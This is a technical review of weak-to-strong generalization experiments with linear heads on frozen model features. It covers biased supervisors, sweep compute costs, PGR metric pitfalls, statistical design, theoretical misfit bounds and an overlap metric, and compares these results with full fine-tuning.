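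Neither study trained linear heads, but a head-only experiment can get closer to human error by giving the supervisor a known human bias. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows which biases heads on frozen features are likely to pick up. The paper tests several methods of finding truth in a model without reliable labels, including linear heads on frozen activations. In one dataset, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character's opinion made the methods worse at finding the correct solution. On a set of political statements, where the task was to judge factual accuracy, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning instead. These results suggest realistic supervisors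 for weak-to-strong experiments, such as one that favours whichever solution the character endorses, although the paper's own experiments were not weak-to-strong.

A researcher can also produce a biased supervisor by training it on unrepresentative data. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) did this with frozen image models, training only the classification heads. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in all but 5% of the original training images. A supervisor trained on such data tends to rely on the background.

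Students of the biased supervisors still outperformed them when trained on data with the same imbalance, but the gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced. A supervisor that relies on the background makes most of its mistakes on images that break the pattern, so including more of these images adds systematic errors to the weak labels. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, more balanced student data helped. A study of a biased supervisor should therefore report how common the exceptions are in both the supervisor's and the student's data, because either share can change the result.

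### Which supervisor to use

Each kind of supervisor suits a different question:

| Supervisor | What it can stand for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on a small frozen model | A judge with less knowledge than the student | Its mistakes may differ from human ones, and the experimenter cannot set them directly |
| Small fine-tuned model | The same, and closest to the main experiments of 2023 | Takes more compute and may beat a head-only ceiling |
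| Head on some of the student's own features | A judge whose every mistake the student can predict | Harsher than most real cases |
| Rule-based bias | One known human habit, such as trusting long or agreeable answers | Real judges have many biases at once |
| Random flips | Careless slips with no pattern | Too easy, because enough data removes them |

For most studies, a small pretrained model is the sensible main supervisor because its mistakes come from a real lack of ability. Its PGR is easier to interpret alongside the PGRs of two artificial supervisors with the same accuracy. If the small model is 72% accurate, the researcher can create one by flipping 28% of the correct labels at random, and the other by training a head on just enough of the student's features to reach 72%. The random flips should match the small model's error rate separately for "yes" and "no". All three supervisors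 should provide hard labels, since soft labels from the small model would also convey its confidence. Both artificial supervisors reuse the stored features, so they require little computation beyond fitting extra heads.

Suppose the PGR is 0.1 with the partial-feature supervisor, 0.4 with the small model and 0.9 with random flips. The student can then predict some, but far from all, of the small model's mistakes. If random flips instead give only 0.4 too, the small model's particular mistakes are probably not the main obstacle. The student more likely has too few examples or too weak a penalty, and a different supervisor of the same accuracy would not help much.

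## What a sweep costs and how to design one

A head-only sweep takes little compute because the strong model runs only once on each task. The researcher can then reuse the stored activations for every supervisor, loss, random seed and set of weak labels. A fine-tuning sweep has to run the strong model again, forwards and backwards, for each combination.

### Compute and storage

Two rules of thumb are enough to estimate the difference. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single additions or multiplications) per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass.

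Suppose the student has 8 billion parameters and each task has 10,000 training examples of 200 tokens, or 2 million tokens per task. The head has 4,096 weights and takes one feature vector per example as input. A sweep over 20 tasks, 10 supervisors, 4 losses and 5 seeds has 4,000 student runs.

| Step | One run | Whole sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting features | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (once per task) |
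| Training heads for 200 epochs | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Full fine-tuning for 2 epochs | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The head-only sweep needs about 1,200 times less compute than the same sweep with fine-tuning, but a single head-only run needs only about six times less. Training the heads takes so little compute that the saving is roughly a factor of 3 × epochs of fine-tuning × runs per task (here 3 × 2 × 200), whatever the size of the student.

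These totals leave out passes over the test set, the ceilings and the supervisors. The first two change the ratio only modestly, but the supervisors can change it a lot. Fine-tuning ten supervisors of 1 billion parameters for each of the 20 tasks takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over seven times as much as extracting the student's features. Both kinds of sweep need this compute, so including it cuts the saving from 1,200-fold to about 140-fold. When the student is frozen, the supervisors may well use the largest share of the compute.

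Fine-tuning also needs more memory, because the Adam optimiser uses a gradient and two running averages for every weight. At 16 bits per number, the 8-billion-parameter student needs at least 64 GB, compared with 16 GB for the weights alone. Burns and colleagues note in their code that users will probably need many GPUs even for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A FLOP count underestimates how long the heads take to train, because each update is so small that most of its time is overhead. If each of the 15,600 updates in a run takes a millisecond, one head takes 16 seconds, and 4,000 heads trained one after another take about 17 hours. Heads that use the same examples can be trained together as columns of one weight matrix, which is much faster.

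Storage is rarely a problem if the researcher keeps one vector per example. At 16 bits per number, the features take about 82 MB per task and layer, so all 32 layers of a typical 8-billion-parameter model take about 52 GB for 20 tasks. Keeping a vector for every token would multiply this by 200, to more than 10 TB. Selecting or averaging tokens before saving is therefore best, unless the head has to learn how to weight them.

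The stored features are valid only for the exact model and text that produced them. A new prompt template, a new checkpoint or a different way of pairing questions with answers means extracting the features again.

### What to vary

The obvious use of a sweep that takes little compute is to test every weak-strong pair in a model family. Burns and colleagues' sweep script takes a list of models and first trains each one on correct labels. It then trains each model on labels from itself and from every model earlier in the list. The script doesn't check model size, so the user has to list the models from smallest to largest.

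A sweep over n models takes n runs on correct labels and n(n + 1)/2 on weak labels. The plotting notebook lists seven models for a full sweep, which means 7 + 28 = 35 runs per dataset and seed. In 21 of the 28 weak-label runs, the supervisor comes earlier in the list than the student. In the other seven, a model learns from a copy of itself. The script saves runs by using each model trained on correct labels as both a supervisor and a ceiling. An older script trains the supervisor, student and ceiling afresh for every pair, so the 21 pairs of different models alone would take 63 runs.

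A head-only version needs only seven extractions per task, because the same features can be used whether a model is the teacher or the student. It can also fit a separate ceiling on the student's own examples with almost no extra compute, which the sweep script does not do.

Pairs in which a model supervises itself have no meaningful PGR, because the supervisor and the ceiling are the same run and the gap between them is zero. They are still a useful control, because with frozen features the student can reproduce every mistake its supervisor makes and so should perform about as well. If it does clearly better, some of the gain in the other pairs may also come from extra data or smoother labels rather than from the larger model's knowledge.

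A sweep can also usefully vary the number of weak labels, training heads on, say, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, with each set containing the smaller ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows why a single quantity can mislead. On synthetic data, a student trained on 75 weak labels fitted them perfectly but stayed close to its supervisor on test data, while one trained on 2,000 overtook its supervisor. The students were small networks that learned their own features, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but the same design works with stored features. As labels are added, test accuracy should keep rising towards the ceiling if the supervisor's mistakes are random. If the student can copy those mistakes, accuracy should level off near the supervisor's, or even fall back towards it. Fitting a ceiling at each quantity shows how much of the shortfall comes from having too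 few examples.

Layer sweeps take even less compute, since one forward pass produces the features for every layer. Repeating all 4,000 runs on each of 32 layers means training 128,000 heads, but this adds only about 1% to the compute for extraction.

Stored features also make it easy to test a head on tasks it was not trained on. Twenty tasks give 400 combinations of training and test task, provided the features come from the same model and layer. When a student is tested on a new dataset, it helps to measure its gap to a ceiling trained on correct labels from that dataset, and to split the gap in two, as *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does for reward models. One part is the gap for a model trained on correct labels from the original dataset, which measures how hard the transfer is even with perfect supervision. The rest is the additional gap from using weak labels. In a head-only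 sweep, the students and ceilings already in the grid are enough to calculate both parts.

Penalised logistic regression reaches the same solution from any starting weights, so changing the random seed matters only if it changes the data. In Burns and colleagues' code, the seed determines both how the examples are split and which answer is paired with each SciQ question. Because the pairing changes the text, features stored for one seed would be wrong for another.

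A better approach is to fix the question-answer pairs once, extract features for the whole pool, and use the seed only to assign questions to the supervisor, the student and the test set. Each split then needs its own supervisor, because the previous one may have trained on examples now assigned to the student. With five splits and fine-tuned supervisors of 1 billion parameters, the saving drops to about 30-fold. With frozen supervisors of the same size, it stays near 270-fold because their stored features can also be reused across splits.

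### A published grid

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a large sweep to study when during pretraining a model becomes able to outperform a weak supervisor. The sweep covers 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly released language models, on one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. With five seeds for each checkpoint and dataset, it required 4,710 student runs, each on 4,000 weak labels.

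Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints were no more accurate than their supervisor. Accuracy rose with later checkpoints, then levelled off but still fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. A few fine-tuning runs on finished models would have covered only the plateau, so they would not have revealed the early failure or how much a result depends on which late checkpoint is used.

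These runs may not have trained only the heads. The paper describes the students as linear heads on a frozen network in one place and as fine-tuned models in another. The training settings look more like fine-tuning, because one epoch (about 250 updates) at a learning rate of 0.00001 would barely move the weights of a new head.

A companion experiment clearly did use frozen features. The researchers fitted a separate linear classifier to every layer of every checkpoint, using the datasets' own labels. Both models have 32 layers, so this comes to about 15,000 classifiers per dataset. The accuracy of the final-layer classifiers rose early in pretraining and then levelled off, much like that of the students. Fine-tuning would not have worked here, because it would have changed the representations that the researchers wanted to measure. However, every checkpoint needs its own feature extraction,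 so this grid saves less compute than one that varies supervisors or losses for a fixed student.

Researchers have also spread their runs over many models or tasks. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) covers 52 models, and EleutherAI compared training methods on 21 datasets.

### When the gap is small

PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so a small gap magnifies every measurement error. All four cases below have a PGR of 0.5, but they react very differently to a change of one point:

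| Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR if student scores 1 point higher | PGR if ceiling scores 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 78% | 79% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 79% | 79.5% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.50 | Undefined |

With 2,000 test examples, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of examples alone, so an error of one point is common.

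Even when the gap is large enough, PGR can rank students differently from accuracy. In Burns and colleagues' image experiment, the larger student was more accurate than the smaller one (64.2% against 60.7%) but had a lower PGR (0.42 against 0.58), because its ceiling was 11 points higher. The larger student would be the better choice as a classifier, though the smaller one might be more interesting to someone studying how much knowledge weak labels can bring out. This is another reason to report the three accuracies alongside PGR.

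Averaging PGRs across tasks can also be misleading. Suppose four tasks have gaps of 10 points and PGRs of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. On a fifth task, the gap is half a point and the student scores 2 points below its supervisor, a PGR of −4. The mean PGR is −0.44, although the student beat its supervisor on four of the five tasks. The median is 0.4. Dividing the average gain by the average gap also gives about 0.4, because tasks with tiny gaps then have little influence.

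Burns and colleagues report the median across their 22 language tasks. Their notebook averages the supervisors' and ceilings' accuracies over seeds before computing PGR, which makes the denominator less noisy. But it keeps any pair whose ceiling is above its supervisor, even by a tenth of a point. A minimum gap of, say, 5 points is safer, as long as the researcher sets it before looking at the students' results. Plotting every task is also useful, because a median hides the failures.

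Some measures avoid the problem by not dividing by this gap. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports how many points each student falls short of its ceiling. For one method the average shortfall was −0.11 points, meaning its students did slightly better than their ceilings on average. This is plainly a tie when measured in points, but a PGR above 1 might make it look like a remarkable success.

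*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes the outperforming ratio, which is the excess error of a strong model trained directly on the small set of correct labels, divided by the student's excess error. A ratio above 1 means that weak supervision worked better than training the strong model on those labels. In a head-only sweep, this baseline requires fitting one more head, using the strong model's features and the correct labels for the supervisor's training examples. The ratio becomes unstable when the student's excess error is close to zero.

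### Counting tasks, not runs

To compare two losses, the researcher should look at students with the same task, supervisor and seed. The supervisor and ceiling are then identical, so the difference in PGR is simply

(student 1 − student 2) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

On a given pair, the more accurate student also has the higher PGR as long as the ceiling is more accurate than the supervisor, so comparing the students' accuracies is enough to tell which loss did better.

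The sweep of 4,000 runs contains 1,000 such comparisons between any two losses, but they are not all independent, because the 50 comparisons within a task share the same examples and stored features. If one loss happens to suit a task, it will probably do better in most of that task's comparisons.

Suppose the true advantage of one loss varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 3 points, and individual comparisons within a task vary by another 1 point. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives a standard error of 0.1 points for the average advantage. The correct figure for drawing conclusions about new tasks is

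√(3²/20 + 1²/1,000) ≈ 0.67 points

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which depends only on the number of tasks. A thousand more seeds would hardly reduce it, whereas doubling the number of tasks to 40 would reduce it to 0.47. Extracting features for 20 more tasks takes about as much compute as three or four fine-tuning runs, so spare compute is better used for more tasks than for more seeds.

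A simple analysis is to average the comparisons within each task and use the 20 averages as the data. If one loss wins on 15 of 20 tasks, a two-sided sign test gives p ≈ 0.04, while 14 wins give p ≈ 0.12. For a confidence interval, one can repeatedly draw 20 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of a task together, and use the spread of the resulting overall averages.

Even tasks may not be fully independent. Four of the 22 language tasks that Burns and colleagues used come from a single collection, ETHICS, so a method that suits its style could win on all four. Pairs of models also overlap, because in the sweep script one model trained on correct labels is the ceiling for several pairs and the supervisor for several others. An unlucky training run of that model affects all of those pairs. If every task uses the same student, the sweep gives little evidence about other students,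 however many tasks it includes.

Shared features can also hide a mistake. If the extraction code reads the wrong token, all 200 runs on that task have the same error and their results agree closely, so repeating them with new seeds won't reveal it. Extracting a few examples again with separate code and comparing the numbers will probably expose the error.

The more settings a sweep tries, the more noise inflates the best score. If 100 settings are equally good and each has an independent measurement error of 1 point, the top scorer will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because neighbouring layers and similar penalties give correlated results, but it is still large enough to justify choosing settings on separate tasks.

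## Predicting from stored features which pairs will generalise

A frozen student can only recombine features it already has, so a researcher can predict part of a run's outcome from those features. These predictions are most useful when there are no correct labels for scoring the students, or when the researcher must choose which pairs to use for a full fine-tuning run.

### Training a head as a projection

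A model's predictions on n examples form a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension per example. The correct answers and the weak labels are two other points in this space. The mean squared difference between two sets of predictions is the squared distance between their points, divided by n. As the weights of a linear head vary, its predictions trace out a flat surface. Training with squared error and no penalty finds the point on this surface closest to the weak labels, which is called the projection of the weak labels onto the surface.

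Suppose the correct answers also lie on the surface. The line from the weak labels to the student meets the surface at a right angle, and the line from the student to the correct answers runs along the surface. The three points form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem

supervisor error = student error + misfit

Here "error" is the mean squared difference from the correct answers, and "misfit" is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is 0.20. A student that copies its supervisor exactly, as in the nested-feature case, has zero misfit and therefore the same error as its supervisor.

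Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a more general version. The allowed heads only have to form a convex set, meaning that the weighted average of any two allowed heads is also allowed. Linear heads with a cap on the size of their weights are one example. The surface may then have an edge, and if the student ends up on the edge, the angle can be wider than a right angle. The equation becomes an inequality:

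student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The same numbers now mean that the student's error is at most 0.20.

The proof is short. Let w be the weak labels, s the student's predictions and f the correct answers. Because the set is convex, the student could move a small fraction t of the way from s towards f and still be allowed. But s is already the closest allowed point to w, so the move cannot bring it any closer:

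E[(s + t(f − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²]

Expanding the left side, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives E[(f − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0. The supervisor's error expands to

E[(f − w)²] = E[(f − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(f − s)(s − w)]

The last term is never negative, so the student's error and the misfit together cannot exceed the supervisor's error.

The proof requires no assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes, and researchers can measure misfit without correct labels. If the conditions hold and they measure a misfit of 0.10, they know the student's error is at least 0.10 lower than its supervisor's, without knowing either error.

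However, the conditions are demanding. One of the allowed heads must give the correct answers exactly, and training must find the best head for the whole population of examples, not just the sample. An L2 penalty acts like a cap on the weights, so too strong a penalty can exclude the correct head.

### How well misfit matched the gain

Charikar and colleagues tested the inequality with heads on frozen features, always on tasks with numerical answers. In their synthetic experiments, a random five-layer network defined the true features. They pretrained a two-layer network as the supervisor and an eight-layer network as the student, then fitted heads for 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. This held when they passed the head's output through a curved function such as a sigmoid, which breaks the convexity condition.

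On real data, they predicted physical properties of molecules, scores for students' essays and ratings in French reviews, with student models of up to 335 million parameters. The gain again largely followed the misfit.

Since the inequality sets an upper limit on each student's error, Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing, among students trained by different supervisors, the one with the smallest supervisor error minus misfit. They tried this on three molecular datasets, each with eight supervisors of different sizes. The rank correlations below, calculated from their averages, measure how closely two ways of ranking the students match the ranking by actual error, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

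| Dataset | Student chosen by the rule | Rank correlation, rule | Rank correlation, supervisor size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | Best of 8 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ESOL | Best of 8 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | Fourth of 8 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Ranking students by the size of their supervisor would have worked better than the rule on two of the three datasets. Eight students per dataset are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results are not good evidence that the rule adds much.

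The limits were also unreliable. For the student chosen on ESOL, the upper limit on the squared error was −0.89, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative, and the actual error was 1.39. The rule also requires the supervisor's error, and a researcher who has the correct labels to measure it could use them to score the students directly.

### When the head cannot express the correct answers

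If no allowed head can match the correct answers exactly, misfit no longer guarantees a gain. Charikar and colleagues prove a version of the inequality for this case, with extra error terms. One grows with the square root of the smallest error that any allowed head can reach. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, as large as the whole misfit in the example above. Another arises because the number of weak labels is limited, and halving this term takes 16 times as many labels.

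They also showed that a large misfit can mean either that the student corrected its supervisor or that it could not follow good labels. When they made the eight-layer network the supervisor and the two-layer network the student, the misfit closely matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, not how much better. The same thing happened with the original roles when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one.

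Li and Cai give the exact relation for a linear head without a penalty:

gain = misfit − 2E[f·q]

Here q = w − s is the part of the weak labels that the student does not reproduce. If the head can express f, then q is at right angles to f and the last term is zero.

Their example shows why unlabelled data cannot determine the last term. Let u, z and v be independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student's features include u and z but not v. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit is 1.

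| Correct function | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The features, the weak labels and the misfit are the same in both rows. The student drops v in both, which hurts when the supervisor was right about v and helps when it was wrong. Li and Cai prove that any method that doesn't use correct labels gets the sign of the gain wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

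A modest number of correct labels can be enough to estimate the gain, because only the average of f·q is missing. If the answers are −1 and 1 and the misfit is 0.10, averaging f·q over 400 correctly labelled examples estimates the gain with a standard error of at most about 0.03. These examples should be ones that neither model trained on.

### Classification losses and calibration

Most weak-to-strong tasks are yes-or-no questions, and a lower squared error does not always mean higher accuracy. If the correct label is 1 and the alternative is −1, a student that outputs 0.6 where its supervisor outputs 0.2 has a smaller error but gives the same answer.

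Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. KL divergence is not symmetric. Ordinary training on soft labels minimises KL(weak label ‖ student), but the proof requires training that minimises KL(student ‖ weak label). With that training, the student's cross-entropy on the true task is lower than the supervisor's by at least the divergence that remains.

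Reversing the order changes how heavily the loss penalises each disagreement. If the supervisor gives 0.5 and the student 0.99, the ordinary divergence is 1.61 and the reversed one is 0.64. The reversed loss therefore penalises a student less for being confident where its supervisor is unsure, and more for being unsure where its supervisor is confident. It also requires soft labels, since with hard labels it is infinite unless the student is equally certain.

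Logistic heads do not form a convex set either, because a single logistic head usually cannot produce the average of two heads' probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k heads, which leaves an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. With k = 100, the gain on language and vision datasets closely followed the KL misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related bound that does not need convexity. Still, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's guarantee does not cover ordinary logistic regression on weak labels, which most head-only runs use.

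Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error can be above or below the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between them, taken in its ordinary order. The bound does not show whether the student is better or worse, but it means a student that copies its supervisor very closely cannot improve on it much.

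The same paper proves a similar result for calibration. On a yes-or-no task, the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most √(1 − e^(−D)), where D is the divergence. The bound is loose, since even a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of about 10 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise harmless answers. Larger students tended to be less well calibrated, and with larger supervisors, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. A more accurate student may therefore give less trustworthy probabilities, which matters if they will be used as soft labels to train another model.

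### What the weak features miss and the strong features cover

Misfit can be measured only after the student has trained. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman derive a prediction from the two models' features alone. Their theory assumes that the supervisor, student and ceiling are all linear heads fitted with squared error and an L2 penalty.

The predicted quantity is the prediction gap, the mean squared difference between the student's and the ceiling's predictions on new examples. If the ceiling is almost perfect, the gap almost equals the student's error. In general, the square root of the student's error is at most the sum of the square roots of the gap and the ceiling's error. For example, if the gap is 0.04 and the ceiling's error is 0.09, the student's error is at most (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25.

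The theory divides each model's features into two parts. The principal representation consists of the directions that can be estimated reliably from a sample of this size, usually those along which the examples vary most. The remaining directions behave roughly like noise. A head can use them to fit its training labels, but what it learns from them has little effect on its predictions for new examples.

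A penalised head reproduces some patterns of labels better than others. If a pattern has strength λ in the principal features and the effective penalty is β, the head reproduces a fraction λ/(λ + β) of it. With β at 0.1, it reproduces 90% of a pattern with strength 0.9 but only 9% of one with strength 0.01. Collecting these fractions for all patterns gives one matrix per model, P_w for the weak model and P_s for the strong one. Up to a small remainder,

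prediction gap = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

where y is the list of n correct labels and I leaves a list unchanged. P_w y is the part of the correct labels that the supervisor reproduces, so (I − P_w)y is the part it misses. Applying P_s then gives the part of this omission that the student's features can express, and therefore learn. The gap is large when the weak features miss much of what the strong features cover.

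One of the paper's examples has a single useful feature per model. The student's feature equals the correct answer, while the supervisor's is a noisy copy with 60% of its variance from the answer and 40% from unrelated noise. The supervisor's error is 0.40. The student has no feature that matches the noise, so it predicts 0.6 times the correct answer, which would always be right if only the sign mattered. Its error is 0.4² = 0.16. This matches the misfit inequality, since the misfit on new examples is 0.24 and 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16.

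### Fitting every weak label and still improving

Now suppose both models in this example also have a very large number of weak noise features. By giving small weights to many of them, the student can match every weak label in its training set almost exactly. Its error on new examples is still 0.16, because the noise in those examples is unrelated to the noise it fitted. This is called benign overfitting, because the student fits the supervisor's mistakes in the training labels but does not repeat most of them on new examples.

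A researcher therefore has to measure misfit on examples the student did not train on. In the example, misfit is close to zero on the training set and 0.24 on new examples. A researcher who checked only the training set would think the student had copied its supervisor almost perfectly.

In classification, benign overfitting explains how the student that Wu and Sahai analyse can far outperform a supervisor it could have copied exactly. Each weak label contains a little information about the correct direction and a lot of error. With enough weak labels, the information adds up along the correct direction, while the student spreads the errors thinly over a huge number of other directions. In their model, the student's accuracy is

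1/2 + arctan(r)/π

where r is the ratio of the signal that survives training to the noise that the student picks up. A ratio of 1 gives 75% accuracy, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

Even with features that emphasise the correct direction, a student with a weaker supervisor needs more weak labels. The features must also greatly outnumber the weak labels, or fitting the errors in those labels will harm the student's predictions. In a simulation that met these conditions, a supervisor trained on only 50 correct labels stayed near guessing, while the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels. In some versions of the model, the student succeeds on weak labels but would have failed if trained directly on the supervisor's small set of correct labels. A model cannot improve itself in this way by supervising a copy with the same features.

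This theory does not cover many head-only runs. With 4,096 features and 10,000 weak labels, a linear head usually cannot fit every label. Wu and Sahai expect a student in their nested set-up to start copying its supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber the features. A run with 500 labels is closer to their conditions. If a head fits all its weak labels, the researcher can compare its accuracy with and without a strong penalty to see whether the overfitting is harmful, as it was for the student trained on 75 labels in *From Linear to Nonlinear*.

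### Computing the overlap and testing it

The formula for the prediction gap contains the correct labels y, which may not be available. Xue and colleagues therefore replace it with a worst case over all possible label patterns. The resulting overlap metric is the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of numbers. For models with stored features, the calculation is short:

```
for model in (weak, strong):
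    X = stored features of model on the same n examples, plus a column of 1s
    X = X projected onto directions with variance >= alpha * largest variance
    K = X times X-transposed / n
    P[model] = K times inverse(K + beta * I)

overlap = largest singular value of P[strong] times (I - P[weak])
```

With 10,000 examples, each n × n matrix takes about 400 MB at 32 bits per number. The calculation uses no labels, but the researcher has to choose alpha, the cut-off for principal directions, and beta, the effective penalty. Xue and colleagues use one pair of values for the strong model and another for all the weak models, which makes four settings.

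They tested the metric on eight datasets. In each set of experiments, they fixed the student and varied the supervisor:

| Tasks | Student | Supervisors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop | MolBERT, a transformer for molecules | 150 small transformers | Heads only |
| Justice and Commonsense, from the ETHICS collection | NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Heads only |
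| SciQ, Amazon Polarity and Cosmos QA | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole models |

The last two rows together cover the 52 language models, including the two students. In all three sets, students with a smaller overlap tended to have lower errors, and Xue and colleagues describe the correlations as strong. The classification tasks also showed this pattern, although the theory is about regression.

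In the fairest test of the settings, which used the embedding models, Xue and colleagues randomly split the supervisors into two groups, chose the settings on one and measured the metric's rank correlation with the student's error on the other. Over 20 splits, the correlation averaged 0.885 on Justice (standard deviation 0.16) and 0.67 on Commonsense (standard deviation 0.20). The metric therefore still correlates with the student's error for supervisors not used to choose the settings, but the correlation in a single group of about 11 supervisors can differ a lot from the average.

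The whole-model experiments are the most surprising, because fine-tuning changes the features the calculation uses. Xue and colleagues used activations from the pretrained models, before any fine-tuning. Final-layer features gave worse results, so they combined normalised activations from different layers. They also chose the best of 98 combinations of settings for each dataset, which makes the headline correlations somewhat optimistic. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6, so tuning alone does not explain the result. A frozen model's features evidently contain information about which supervisors will work well in full fine-tuning.

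The metric also reflected differences that model size did not. Among the smaller language models, size predicted the student's error poorly, but overlap was still closely related to it. In the molecular experiments, some supervisors with a hidden size of 64 produced better students than others with a hidden size of 128, probably because the smaller supervisors had been pretrained for longer.

However, a low overlap predicts that the student will come close to its ceiling, not that it will beat its supervisor by much. If the supervisor is a copy of the student with the same features and settings, the overlap is at most 0.25, because each pattern contributes p(1 − p), where p is the fraction that a head reproduces. The student would probably do well, but it could improve very little on its supervisor. Predicting PGR therefore also requires estimates of the supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracy.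 Liu and colleagues treat the similarity between the two models' representations as a key quantity for the gain itself.

The existing tests also provide little evidence about choosing a student, since each set of experiments has only one. No published study seems to have fixed the settings in advance and then predicted the results for new pairs of models. A head-only sweep is well suited to such a test because the researcher can calculate the overlap for every pair from the stored features. The researcher could choose the four settings on half of the tasks, record a predicted ranking of the pairs for the other half, and only then fit the students. The supervisor's accuracy on held-out examples is the natural baseline, because a researcher who trained the supervisor on correct labels can set some of them aside to measure it. If the overlap does not rank the students better than this accuracy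 does, using it does not improve the choice of supervisor.

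## How closely linear heads tracked full fine-tuning in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues ran head-only experiments on language tasks alongside their main fine-tuning experiments. They found that heads were much faster and easier to work with, that fine-tuning gave better results, and that the trends were "qualitatively similar". The one chart they published of the head-only results supports a weaker claim than that phrase might suggest.

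### The direct comparison

The chart shows how test accuracy changes with the student's pretraining compute on eight of the 22 language tasks, with one line per supervisor and another for heads trained on correct labels. Supervisors and students are all heads on frozen models, trained with the 200-epoch recipe described earlier. The chart contains no fine-tuning results, so readers have to find the same task in a separate chart and compare the two by eye. Burns and colleagues also replaced task names with numbers for confidentiality, which makes it hard to judge whether the eight resemble any task of interest.

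Across the language tasks, fine-tuned students almost always beat their supervisors, and PGR rose with the size of both models. "Qualitatively similar" presumably means that heads showed broadly the same pattern, but the two methods could still differ greatly on individual tasks. Suppose fine-tuning gives PGRs of 20%, 40% and 60% on three tasks, and heads give 45%, 25% and 35%. Every student beats its supervisor under both methods, but the first task has the lowest PGR with fine-tuning and the highest with heads. A researcher who used heads to find where weak supervision works worst would pick the second task instead of the first.

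Ruling this out would require each task's PGR under both methods, or at least the correlation between them. Burns and colleagues give neither in their text. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) had already compared heads with fine-tuning task by task, for image models trained on correct labels. A model pretrained with full supervision averaged 65.6% with fine-tuning and 57.3% with heads. Two models pretrained partly without labels were 1 to 2 points behind it with fine-tuning but 4 to 5 points behind with heads. The paper explains that their features were useful but not linearly separable, and it calls heads a poor proxy for how well a model learns new tasks from few examples. None of those experiments used weak labels, so they don't contradict Burns and colleagues. They do show that two methods can give broadly similar results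 but still differ on which model is better, and by how much.

The choice of tasks and models also limits the comparison. Seven of the chart's eight tasks are among the eight on which Burns and colleagues tuned their methods, so the chart contains little evidence from held-out tasks. Its compute axis is labelled from a millionth to a hundredth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, while the axis for the fine-tuning results extends to GPT-4 itself. The head-only comparison therefore seems to leave out the largest students, which gave some of the most striking fine-tuning results.

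Prompting, which also leaves the weights unchanged, gives some indirect evidence about large models. On seven tasks, Burns and colleagues put five labelled examples into the prompt instead of training on them. With correct labels, this worked poorly for most model sizes but became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks for the largest models. With weak labels, it worked poorly for small students but matched or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest. Linear heads might also catch up with fine-tuning as models grow. But a prompt lets the model process the labelled examples together with the question, which a head can't do. Burns and colleagues also suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning from similar tasks in the pretraining data.

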